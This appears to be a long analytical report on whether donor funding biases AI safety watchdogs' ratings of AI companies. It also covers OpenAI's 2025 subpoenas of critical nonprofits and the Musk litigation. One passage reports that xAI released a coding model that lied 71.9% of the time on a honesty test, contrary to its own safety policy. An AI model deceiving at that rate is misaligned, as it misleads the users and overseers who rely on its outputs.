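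One governance criterion is whether a company has an oversight body outside its board. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of its directors. DeepMind got 10%, and the other ten companies got zero. If this criterion makes up more than about 5% of the governance score, scoring the Trust at zero would eliminate Anthropic's overall lead over OpenAI. SaferAI had good reason to include the criterion, because it borrowed its criteria from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where independent oversight is normal. But the study can't show whether a process works, because it only checks whether the company describes one.

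SaferAI has a more direct conflict of interest with G42, whose safety framework it helped write, as the study discloses in its footnotes. G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. G42 could have scored this well without favoritism, because a framework SaferAI helped write would naturally contain the things SaferAI looks for.

The Future of Life Institute's index ranked the companies in a similar order, but Tallinn co-founded the institute, so the index isn't a fully independent check. Musk's past gifts to the institute apparently did little to help xAI's ranking, which fell from fourth to seventh in the summer 2026 edition.

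Wang and colleagues are the only scorers in the table to put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. They turned eight promises to the White House, which covered matters such as watermarking and public education as well as dangerous capabilities, into 30 yes-or-no indicators. OpenAI met 25 and Anthropic 24. Two of them scored every item separately and initially disagreed on 117 of 480, so a gap of one indicator means very little. Still, the result suggests that Anthropic's lead elsewhere in the table may depend on who writes the criteria.

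### What the watchdogs have written about Anthropic

Stein-Perlman published the sharpest early criticism on AI Lab Watch on May 27, 2024. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* questioned the body that Anthropic presents as a safeguard against the profit motive. The Trust was due to elect a majority of Anthropic's board by 2027. But Anthropic had said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and it had not published the threshold. Stein-Perlman pointed out that a few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might be able to reach it. Even if they never used this power, the threat of it could keep the trustees compliant.

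Anthropic had also not said whether the Trust had elected a director in fall 2023, as planned. Stein-Perlman could think of no good reason to withhold the details, except that they would make Anthropic look bad, and asked the company to publish the Trust Agreement. The post accepted that some outside check on the trustees might be sensible but objected to the secrecy.

The concern remained when Anthropic filed confidentially to list its shares in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported at the time on a paper that described Anthropic's structure as preferable to OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement.

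This post is good evidence that Stein-Perlman was willing to criticize Anthropic in public. It is weaker evidence about whether money changes behavior, because the site had described itself as unfunded less than a month earlier, and Tallinn's fund did not list it for a grant until 2025. Criticizing Anthropic also does not seem to have been unpopular with the people a small watchdog would want to impress. The post earned 134 points on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers overlap heavily with the donors' circles, while a post by Stein-Perlman nine days earlier, which called DeepMind's safety framework weak and unambitious, earned 54.

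SaferAI criticized Anthropic after Tallinn's fund recommended SaferAI for funding. Anthropic's score in SaferAI's ratings fell between October 2024 and July 2025, partly because the company had dropped commitments on insider threats days before it released its Claude 4 models. Campos told TIME, "That's very bad process." Campos was harsher about Google, calling its release of Gemini 2.5 without safety information an "egregious failure." Google DeepMind replied that the ratings left out much of its safety work, which is true because the study counts only written commitments.

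The Midas Project has criticized Anthropic more severely than either. Gallagher accused four developers of breaking their own rules. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its policy seemed to require. Google had updated its Deep Think system, more than doubling an earlier model's score on a reasoning test, but cited safety evaluations of the earlier model. Google said it had also run additional evaluations. xAI had promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test, but a week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that AI Lab Watch had pointed out the same violation in 2025.

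Gallagher considered Anthropic's case the most important, though not the worst. Anthropic had written a second, less detailed safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53, so the more detailed promises in its other framework had no legal force. In February 2026 it also dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher quoted Holden Karnofsky, the Coefficient Giving co-founder who now works at Anthropic, as evidence of commercial pressure. Karnofsky said the old rules had created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, but he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

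Stelling and colleagues were gentler about Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause. They noted the change and credited the company for explaining it at length, whereas xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened their frameworks without clear explanations. Two groups are too few to establish a link between Tallinn's money and gentler criticism, although SaferAI has been recommended for more of it than the Midas Project. It is also reasonable to treat a change differently when the company has explained it.

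Comparing scores and criticisms would still miss favoritism in the choice of targets. The Midas Project compiled the OpenAI Files about one company, and it accused OpenAI of breaking the law and Anthropic of changing the rules. Both could have innocent explanations. OpenAI was trying to restructure a nonprofit, which made its governance newsworthy. Anthropic's legal framework was so loose that, by Gallagher's account, an auditor would probably find the company had followed it.

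### Telling bias from better conduct

Anthropic's high scores could come from biased graders, or from honest graders if Anthropic behaves better than its rivals. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing cases where the funding differs but the conduct is the same.

SaferAI's first two rounds of scores come closest to testing this. If Tallinn's money had made SaferAI softer on Anthropic, Anthropic should have gained on the other companies. Instead, its score fell while Meta's rose from 14% to 22% and xAI's from 0% to 18%. This is only weak evidence against bias, because SaferAI adopted a more detailed method between the rounds and the companies changed their policies. AI Lab Watch would be a better test because it began without funding, but Stein-Perlman redid the content from scratch for the *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, so a change in Anthropic's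 score could reflect the new criteria.

A more convincing test would be to have graders with no ties to AI safety donors rescore the passages SaferAI quoted, with the company names removed. SaferAI has published its score, supporting quotes and reasoning for each of 780 combinations of company and criterion. Anthropic's lead should shrink if it came from favoritism, but not if it came from firmer promises. The graders might recognize some companies from their wording, but the test would take little work compared with the original study.

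Regrading can't detect bias in the choice of criteria, because the new graders would use the same criteria. Detecting that bias requires criteria written by someone else, such as the White House promises that Wang and colleagues used. A test for selection would also have to include the applicants whom the fund turned down. If they were as good as the successful applicants but much more critical of Anthropic, it would be hard to dismiss the charge that the fund favors less critical applicants. The fund does not publish the information needed for this comparison.

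Extensive self-censorship looks unlikely, since all three groups have criticized Anthropic by name, two of them after Tallinn's fund had recommended them for grants. Selection, in which funders choose groups that already think Anthropic is the best of the labs, is harder to rule out because such groups would still sincerely criticize it.

### Evidence from other fields

Researchers have studied funder influence most thoroughly in medicine. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favorable results and 34% more likely to reach favorable conclusions. Differences in study quality, as measured by standard checks, did not explain the gap. A company can get a flattering result from a well-run trial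 by testing its drug against a weak alternative. Similarly, a watchdog can favor one AI developer through the categories it chooses for a scorecard.

Funding makes a bigger difference where authors have more room for judgment. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews of the evidence on secondhand smoke. Of the reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that secondhand smoke was not harmful, compared with 13% of reviews by other authors. Tobacco companies chose whom to support, so the gap probably reflects their choice of sympathetic authors as well as their influence on what authors concluded.

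*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand et al., 2021) is a closer parallel. It examined corporate charity and comments on proposed US federal regulations from 2003 to 2016. Shortly after a company gave to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments also resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did. This timing is harder to explain if companies simply give to groups that have always agreed with them, although a company might still time its gifts to help an ally speak up.

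For think tanks, the evidence is mostly correlational. In *Corporate Funding and Ideological Polarization About Climate Change*, Justin Farrell (2016) analyzed 40,785 texts produced between 1993 and 2013 by 164 organizations skeptical of climate change, including think tanks. Organizations with corporate funding were more likely to produce polarizing material, and they wrote about different themes than those without it. Farrell's data can't separate the effect of companies changing what the groups wrote from the effect of companies choosing suitable groups to fund.

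Nonprofit news shows a milder form of funder influence. Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright (2019), in *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism*, drew on 74 interviews with people involved in foundation-funded international news. The foundations did not try to dictate content, but their money moved journalists toward longer pieces on particular themes and toward work that could show an impact. Interviews can't measure how large this effect was, and journalists may be reluctant to admit to more serious influence.

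The medical percentages don't apply directly to AI watchdogs. A drug company often designs the trial of its own product, while Tallinn is one investor among many and gives through a panel of evaluators, which should make direct influence weaker. But a watchdog's grades involve more judgment than a drug trial, and watchdogs have far fewer alternative funders than a university does. The newsroom study is probably the best guide to how AI donors behave, and it suggests that they influence which topics groups work on but not what the groups conclude.

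### Critics of the donors and of the developers

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made a broader accusation in November 2025, blaming American distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of groups concerned with extreme AI risks. Weiss-Blatt estimated that a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz and Tallinn, had spent more than $1 billion on the cause, and described the result as a top-down movement.

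Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, replied that it supports nonpartisan work on AI's risks and also wants AI's benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism (the charitable movement that many of these donors support), said the field was more fragmented than Sacks suggested. Adelstein also argued that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, which are not the donors' main concerns.

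Sacks is right that a few donors pay for much of this field. Adelstein's point about fragmentation doesn't fully answer him, because donors can produce hundreds of like-minded groups through their choice of whom to fund, even if the groups never coordinate. But the claim that donors manufactured public distrust of AI needs much better evidence. Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, and only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many ways that the gap is almost no evidence of what donations did. The four watchdogs also account for very little of the money, since Tallinn's fund recommended about $1.4 million for them over two years, or 0.14% of Weiss-Blatt's total.

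Sacks's accusation also differs from the charge of favoring Anthropic, because he thinks the money makes these groups too hard on the whole industry. The low scores give him some support, as no developer got more than 35% in SaferAI's 2025 ratings or on AI Lab Watch's final scorecard. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they chose an aspirational standard and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also calculated that a company could score 51% by adopting the best practices its peers already use, so their standard is less unrealistic than the low scores make it look.

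Other critics worry that developers will buy off their opponents. In spring 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year on causes including disease research, economic disruption and AI safety. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, suspected that the spending was partly meant to make critics go easier on the company. Habryka thought a company trying to win over its opponents would naturally fund good things. The journalist Kelsey Piper disliked the implication that, because doing good makes a company harder to criticize, it is worse than doing something useless.

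Piper's reply is persuasive for medical research, which is valuable whatever OpenAI's motives. It would be less persuasive if the foundation paid a group that grades OpenAI. The Midas Project bans corporate gifts but does not make clear whether the ban covers gifts from a charity that controls a company it monitors.

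## What OpenAI demanded in its 2025 subpoenas

In the summer and fall of 2025, OpenAI's lawyers sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized its restructuring, including Encode and the Midas Project. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Elon Musk or other competitors were backing the groups. But it also told several of them to name every donor and turn over everything they had about OpenAI's structure.

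### How a third-party subpoena works

During discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side collects evidence, the parties can subpoena documents from people outside the case. Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs these third-party subpoenas in federal court.

A judge does not have to approve a subpoena in advance. Under *Rule 45. Subpoena*, as published by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, a court clerk can give a party a signed blank form, or a lawyer who may practice in that court can sign the subpoena alone. Courts once issued each subpoena by specific order, but this became a burden, and a 1991 revision let lawyers issue their own.

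The lawyer must send a copy to the other parties in the lawsuit before serving the subpoena, but no judge has to read it. Any adult who isn't a party can then deliver it anywhere in the United States. Outside the country, the rule provides only for serving US nationals and residents.

The recipient can comply or, if they think the demand is improper, send the lawyer a written objection to some or all of it. The objection is due within 14 days of service or by the compliance date, whichever comes first. After objecting, the recipient doesn't have to produce the disputed documents unless a court orders it. A recipient who withholds documents as privileged must say so and describe them well enough for the other side to assess the claim.

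The recipient can also file a motion to quash, which asks a court to cancel or narrow the subpoena. The court must do so if the subpoena allows too little time, requires privileged material or imposes an undue burden. A ruling gives more certainty than an objection, but the recipient has to go to court to get it. Ignoring the subpoena is risky because a court can hold the recipient in contempt for disobeying it without an adequate excuse.

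If the recipient objects, the sender can enforce the subpoena only by filing a motion to compel in the district where the recipient would hand over the documents. That place must be within 100 miles of where the recipient lives, works or regularly does business. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project lived in Oklahoma, so OpenAI would probably have had to start in a federal court there to enforce a subpoena against him. That court could have transferred the dispute to California if Johnston agreed or the circumstances were exceptional.

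Any court order to produce documents must protect those who are not parties to the lawsuit from significant expense. The sender of a subpoena must also avoid imposing an undue burden, and a court can make a sender who ignores this duty pay the recipient's legal fees.

A two-page letter from a lawyer can therefore stop a subpoena until the sender persuades a judge to enforce it. Every subpoena must include the part of the rule that sets out these protections, but a small nonprofit that has never dealt with one would still need a lawyer to know how much it could safely refuse.

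### Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's counterclaims

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He left its board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In February 2024 he sued OpenAI in a California state court, accusing it of abandoning its founding promises. He withdrew that suit in June, the day before a hearing, and filed a broader one in federal court two months later.

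In November 2024 Musk asked the federal court to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. Before the judge ruled, a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.375 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. The board unanimously rejected the offer, and in March 2025 the court refused to block the restructuring.

OpenAI (2025) countersued on April 9, accusing Musk and xAI of unfair competition and of interfering with its relationships with investors, employees and customers. Both claims were based on the offer, which OpenAI called a sham meant to disrupt its fundraising. The offer letter included no evidence of financing, and OpenAI said the price was a joking reference to a character in a science fiction series.

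In its counterclaims, OpenAI presented Musk's offer as the latest step in a long campaign of harassment. It listed press attacks, posts on X, a demand for corporate records, lawsuits, and Musk's support for a six-month pause in training the most advanced models. It did not accuse Musk of paying nonprofits to criticize the company. But the counterclaims gave OpenAI a reason to look for such payments, because secret funding of its opponents would have fit the campaign it alleged.

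In its counterclaims, OpenAI also relied on a watchdog's work to argue that a takeover by Musk would threaten safety. It cited TIME's report on SaferAI's first ratings, in which xAI scored zero out of five. Within about four months, OpenAI was serving subpoenas on other small groups that monitored AI companies.

### Who received the subpoenas

Much of the evidence about the subpoenas comes from documents and statements that the people involved posted online. Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of them in the newsletter post *OpenAI #15*. Mowshowitz has harshly criticized OpenAI and helped to recommend Encode for funding, so is not a neutral commentator, but the post is useful because it reproduces what both sides wrote.

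Encode was one of the first recipients. In early August, OpenAI served one subpoena on the organization and another on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's to the door as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said the visit should not have been a surprise. He said that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers and that the delivery firm had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

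On August 19, OpenAI also tried to serve the Midas Project. Johnston was traveling in California when a roommate texted that a man was at the door with legal documents, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) in The Verge. OpenAI had hired a process server from Smoking Gun Investigations, an Oklahoma company. Two 15-page subpoenas eventually arrived by email, one for the Midas Project and one for Johnston personally.

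Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, also received a personal subpoena in August. The institute itself received one on October 2.

OpenAI also subpoenaed Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST); Ekō, an online campaign group; the San Francisco Foundation, a charitable grantmaker; and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, which opposed the restructuring. It is unclear exactly when these four received their subpoenas. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported on October 15 that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven groups, and Field's article named all seven on October 20.

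OpenAI pursued the Coalition on thin evidence. Its chair, Jeffrey Gardner, who taught test prep for the law school entrance exam, lived in a house owned by Tesla Place, LLC. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits* reports that OpenAI saw a possible link to Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, and called Gardner a "prop" for a hidden opponent. The elderly couple who owned the house told the San Francisco Standard that their street used to be called Tesla Street.

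The recipients had little in common except their concerns about the restructuring. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and had since campaigned with several of the groups, said this about four of them. Encode and the Midas Project had worked on the open letter that asked OpenAI seven questions. Encode and LASST had joined another letter, Not For Private Gain, and Ekō had run a petition. Only Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case. The San Francisco Foundation, which Page did not mention, had asked California's attorney general to protect the OpenAI nonprofit's assets.

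However, not every group that criticized the restructuring reported receiving a subpoena. The Tech Oversight Project, which published the OpenAI Files with the Midas Project, had not reported one when Field's article appeared.

AI Lab Watch and SaferAI are not among the seven groups, and neither appears to have disclosed a subpoena since. Both had given OpenAI poor scores, but neither was prominent in the fight over the company's restructuring. SaferAI is also French, which would have made it harder to serve with a subpoena. OpenAI's lawyers therefore seem to have subpoenaed the two of the four main watchdogs that campaigned against its corporate plans, but not the two that mainly graded its safety work.

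### What OpenAI asked for

Kwon published the nine requests OpenAI had sent to Encode and Calvin and said people could judge for themselves what the subpoena was about.

Five of the requests focused on Musk. OpenAI wanted records of any part he or his companies had played in founding Encode. It also asked about any money from him, communications with him about OpenAI or the lawsuit, coordination with him on Encode's advocacy, and role he had in the open letter. Two of these requests also covered Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and the Future of Life Institute. Musk had given money to the institute, and OpenAI said he had tried to get Zuckerberg to join the $97.375 billion offer to buy OpenAI. A sixth request covered that offer and any other attempt to buy the company or its assets.

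The remaining three requests applied even if Encode had never had any contact with Musk:

- documents "sufficient to show" all of Encode's funding sources, including each donor's identity and the amount and date of each gift
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure, and any actual or possible change to it
- all documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI

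The wording affected how much work each request involved. Encode could have met the funding request with one spreadsheet, because "sufficient to show" doesn't require every letter and receipt, though the spreadsheet would still have revealed every donor. For the other two requests, Encode would have had to search for all its emails, texts and drafts about the restructuring and about SB 53, a bill it had spent months trying to pass. The SB 53 request mentioned coordination with Musk, but only as one example of what OpenAI wanted.

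According to Calvin, the request for private messages about SB 53 covered conversations with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. The bill, which included protections for whistleblowers at AI companies, was still before the legislature when OpenAI served the subpoena.

OpenAI sent the Midas Project a similar list of demands, without the SB 53 request. OpenAI asked about the group's links to Musk and Meta and requested the name of every donor, with dates and amounts. It also requested everything the group had on OpenAI's governance and structure, and all documents about any for-profit company's investment in OpenAI. Johnston said that complying would have meant listing every journalist, congressional office, partner organization and former employee the group had talked to about the restructuring.

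Complying with this request could have revealed to OpenAI which former employees had spoken to Johnston in confidence. The Midas Project had gathered material for the OpenAI Files partly through such conversations, and it also held private information about people who signed the open letter.

OpenAI's subpoena to LASST covered two other California bills, SB 1047 and AB 501. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the stricter predecessor to SB 53, in 2024. AB 501 might have prevented OpenAI's conversion. Judith Bell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief impact officer, said OpenAI asked a few specific questions about Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta but also wanted everything the foundation had about its structure and governance.

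The table shows the requests known from the published documents and from accounts by Page and the recipients.

| Recipient | Links to Musk or Meta | All funders | OpenAI's structure | Legislation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode and Calvin | Yes | Yes, with dates and amounts | Yes | SB 53 |
| The Midas Project and Johnston | Yes | Yes, with dates and amounts | Yes, plus investments in OpenAI | None |
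| LASST | Not reported | Yes | Yes | SB 1047 and AB 501 |
| Ekō | Not reported | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| San Francisco Foundation | Yes | Not reported | Yes | Not reported |

Less is known about what OpenAI demanded from the other two groups. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, called its subpoenas "quite broad," like those sent to Encode and others. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the subpoenas were meant to reveal who funded the groups and whether those backers held stakes in competitors worth billions of dollars, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

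Part of the answer to O'Leary's question was already public, though it did not involve Musk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had listed on a public website its 2024 recommendations that Jaan Tallinn's money go to Encode and the Midas Project. OpenAI was therefore right to suspect that some of its critics had a donor with a stake in a competitor, but that competitor was Anthropic, which the watchdogs also criticized.

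### How the groups replied

Encode refused to hand over any documents. Calvin told Goldman that Encode's lawyers sent a formal objection, which OpenAI had not answered by October 10. Kwon also said that Calvin's lawyer denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest, and he described the exchanges as civil. Calvin said the requests about Musk were easy to answer because no such documents existed.

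Kwon argued that asking for "all" documents is standard because lawyers expect to negotiate a narrower set. Discovery often works this way, but if OpenAI never responded to Encode's objection, it never negotiated, and so never offered to drop the SB 53 request or limit it to Musk.

After finding a lawyer and talking to other recipients, Johnston learned that the Midas Project did not have to produce everything OpenAI had requested. Field reported in October 2025 that the group had so far avoided doing so, though it may have handed over some material. Johnston said he would gladly have answered a simple question about Musk's money with "man I wish."

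He also pointed out that the Midas Project's Form 990 showed income of less than $75,000 for 2024, so any gift from Musk that year would have been small. The form could not have ruled out a gift in 2025, when the group published the OpenAI Files.

The San Francisco Foundation had answered OpenAI's main question months before the subpoena. Bell said foundation staff met OpenAI representatives to ask about the restructuring and told them the foundation had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise. By Bell's account, the representatives didn't answer the foundation's questions.

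The Coalition, like Encode, denied any ties to Musk or Meta. It is unclear how the Coalition, LASST, Ekō, the San Francisco Foundation and the Future of Life Institute formally responded to their subpoenas.

OpenAI does not appear to have filed a motion to compel against any of the seven groups. On October 10 Kwon wrote that discovery was closed, "and that's that," but complained that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. If discovery had closed for the whole case, it closed no more than eight days after OpenAI served the Future of Life Institute, before the usual 14 days to object had passed.

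A magistrate judge had already blocked some discovery in late August, barring further inquiry for the time being into Musk's offer and Meta's involvement in it, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025).

### The publicity in October 2025

The San Francisco Standard first reported on the subpoenas in September. Its coverage focused on OpenAI's suspicions about Musk and Zuckerberg. Calvin had not yet revealed the request about SB 53 because he wanted the bill debated on its merits and feared that a public fight between Encode and OpenAI would distract from it.

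Newsom signed the bill at the end of September, and on October 10 Calvin gave his full account on X. He accused OpenAI of using Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He conceded that if OpenAI had only subpoenaed Encode about its funders and any contact with Musk, it might have been acting in good faith, but he objected to the visit to his home and the demand for his private messages about legislation.

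Calvin also spoke out because Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had written that the company "worked to improve" SB 53. During negotiations over the bill, OpenAI had urged Newsom's office to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's AI Code of Practice. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from much of the law.

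Kwon replied the same day that Encode had been among the first outside groups to support Musk in court and that its funding was not fully disclosed. He argued that it was reasonable to ask why a safety organization would side with Musk and whether a competitor was involved. He called subpoenas routine and said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had commented on how to align it with other rules.

Encode's brief addressed a narrower question than Kwon's description suggests. According to Page, the question was whether blocking the restructuring would serve the public interest, and the brief included information about who had funded it.

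Johnston then described the Midas Project's subpoenas. The court case was a weaker explanation for these because the group had filed nothing in it. Kwon answered that several groups, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project," had run campaigns that supported Musk's opposition to the restructuring. His description of the Midas Project was misleading, because the group had started months before OpenAI's restructuring plan became public in the fall of 2024.

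Johnston suspected that the timing had more to do with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were about to decide whether to approve the restructuring. He thought OpenAI might have wanted to overwhelm its critics with paperwork during those weeks. No internal OpenAI document has emerged to support this, and the schedule of Musk's lawsuit could also explain the timing.

The most notable dissent came from Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who shared Calvin's thread and wrote that "this doesn't seem great," while acknowledging that saying so might endanger his career. He was speaking personally and took no position on SB 53. He agreed that Musk was "out to get us" but said OpenAI could fight him using the large amount of information already public.

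Achiam compared the episode with an earlier crisis over nondisparagement agreements, when OpenAI had threatened to take back departing employees' equity. He said the company had recognized and corrected that mistake. He concluded that OpenAI would lose public trust if it even seemed to target "the little guy." He worried that small, borderline decisions could add up to a dangerous use of power if nobody objected.

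Achiam's criticism carries weight because he still worked at OpenAI and otherwise defended it warmly. But he did not claim to know why the lawyers wrote such broad requests, so his posts are not evidence that anyone intended to intimidate the groups. Kwon continued to defend the subpoenas, and OpenAI does not seem to have withdrawn them or apologized.

Bell told Field she was more concerned that the argument over subpoenas was drawing attention away from the restructuring, including who would control the OpenAI nonprofit's assets and how much of the new company the nonprofit would own. OpenAI completed the restructuring before the end of the month.

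### The 2026 trial

OpenAI continued its accusations against Musk as the trial approached. On April 6, 2026, Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate possible "improper and anti-competitive behavior" in Musk's efforts to stop the restructuring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). By then it was clear that Zuckerberg had never joined Musk's offer for OpenAI.

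The trial opened in Oakland on April 27 and lasted three weeks. On May 18, the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring his claims, and the jury found that he knew about OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" to support the jury's finding, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

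The verdict depended on what Musk knew and when, and the jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, the question that most interested the nonprofits. OpenAI's victory therefore doesn't show that Encode was wrong to oppose the restructuring, and it isn't evidence of who funded the company's critics.

There seems to be no public evidence that Musk paid for any of the seven groups' campaigns against the restructuring. His earlier gifts to the Future of Life Institute are the only known financial link, and they were public long before OpenAI sent its subpoenas. The lack of evidence would be more conclusive if the groups had opened all their files, but Encode refused to do so and the Midas Project avoided it. However, Musk was a party to the case, so OpenAI could ask him directly for records of any payments.

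## Ordinary discovery or intimidation

OpenAI says it was gathering evidence for a lawsuit, but several of the groups it subpoenaed say it was trying to scare them. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can want information from a critic and also welcome the trouble the request causes.

Intimidation by legal process means using a legal procedure mainly to frighten or burden people into giving up something they are entitled to do. A subpoena exists to collect evidence. Even a polite one can be intimidation if the sender doesn't need the evidence, but expense and unpleasantness don't make a needed subpoena illegitimate.

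Outsiders can't see what OpenAI's lawyers intended, so they have to judge by what the lawyers asked for and how they behaved. Four tests help:

- Relevance: would the documents help to prove or disprove a claim or defense in the lawsuit?
- Breadth: does the request cover much more than the sender needs?
- Burden: how hard would it be for someone outside the lawsuit to comply, and could the sender get the same information from a party?
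- Another purpose: does anything suggest that the sender wanted the documents, or the trouble of producing them, for a reason unrelated to the lawsuit?

Lawyers often ask for more than they need, so an overbroad request alone doesn't establish intimidation. But the less useful a document would be in court, the more reason there is to suspect that whoever requested it wanted it for something else.

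### What the law requires

Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits discovery to material that is relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case. The relevance requirement is easy to meet because a document can be relevant even if it would settle nothing by itself. A single email from Musk to Encode about OpenAI would probably have been relevant.

Proportionality is the more serious limit. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Case Amplifies Legal Tension Between Discovery, Privacy*, proportionality depends on the importance of the issues, the money in dispute, the parties' resources, and whether the burden outweighs the benefit. Judges also consider whether the subpoena's sender could get the information more easily elsewhere. Some of these factors helped OpenAI. Musk's lawsuit threatened the restructuring of one of the world's most valuable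 private companies, and a party with that much at stake can usually request broad discovery. But the benefit of searching Encode's files depended on how likely it was that Encode was connected to Musk.

Courts are more protective of people outside the lawsuit. *Legal Voice v. Stormans* (2013) is a useful precedent because it also involved a subpoena to an advocacy group. A pharmacy owner challenging Washington State's rules on emergency contraception subpoenaed Legal Voice, a women's rights organization. The federal appeals court that covers California held that when a judge orders an outsider to hand over documents, the party that wanted them must pay any significant expense, and it considered $20,000 significant. This protection applies only once a judge issues an order, so it could not help a group like Encode, which objected and never heard back.

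By signing a discovery request, a lawyer certifies that it has no improper purpose, such as harassment. A judge can penalize a lawyer who breaks this rule, but only after someone takes the matter to court and persuades the judge.

### Why anti-SLAPP laws give little help

A SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, is a lawsuit filed mainly to silence a critic with legal costs. Many US states have laws against them. In California, a person facing a claim over their speech on a public issue can ask the court to dismiss it early. If the plaintiff can't then show that the claim has a reasonable chance of succeeding, the court dismisses it and the plaintiff must pay the critic's legal fees.

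Anti-SLAPP laws protect people from legal claims, and OpenAI made no claim against Encode or the Midas Project, so the two groups had nothing to ask a court to dismiss. In *Tendler* (2008), a California appeals court held that the state's anti-SLAPP law did not cover a rabbi's request for a subpoena to identify anonymous bloggers. California later let some people recover their legal fees after defeating a subpoena meant to unmask an anonymous internet speaker, but Calvin and Johnston had criticized OpenAI under their own names.

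Musk's case was also in federal court, where judges apply only parts of state anti-SLAPP laws or none of them. A nonprofit that receives a subpoena there has to rely on the ordinary right to object or ask a judge to cancel it, and it usually pays its own lawyer even if it wins. The sender of an overbroad subpoena risks paying much less than someone who files a SLAPP in California, who may have to pay both sides' legal fees.

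### OpenAI's justification

The counterclaims OpenAI filed in April 2025 and Jason Kwon's statements that October together form a reasonable argument for questioning some of the groups.

According to OpenAI, Musk called for a pause on advanced AI in March 2023, days after secretly incorporating xAI. His personal lawyer then obtained confidential OpenAI documents without revealing that Musk was building a competitor. Musk later promoted a letter, supposedly from disgruntled OpenAI employees, that many people recognized as a hoax. He urged two state attorneys general to force an auction of the nonprofit's assets, and he recruited business associates for his 2025 offer to buy them. One associate, the investor Ron Baron, suggested on television that the point of the offer was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI.

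These are one side's allegations. If they are accurate, Musk hid his interests and worked through other people, so it was sensible for OpenAI to wonder whether he was also paying its critics.

Kwon also said that the groups had campaigned for the same result as Musk. They had, but this is poor evidence of coordination because so many people opposed the restructuring for their own reasons. Mowshowitz quotes the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who said that most people working on AI safety were skeptical of it. Delaware's attorney general, whom nobody suspected of being funded by Musk, had also filed an amicus brief in his case, as the former litigator Michael Page pointed out.

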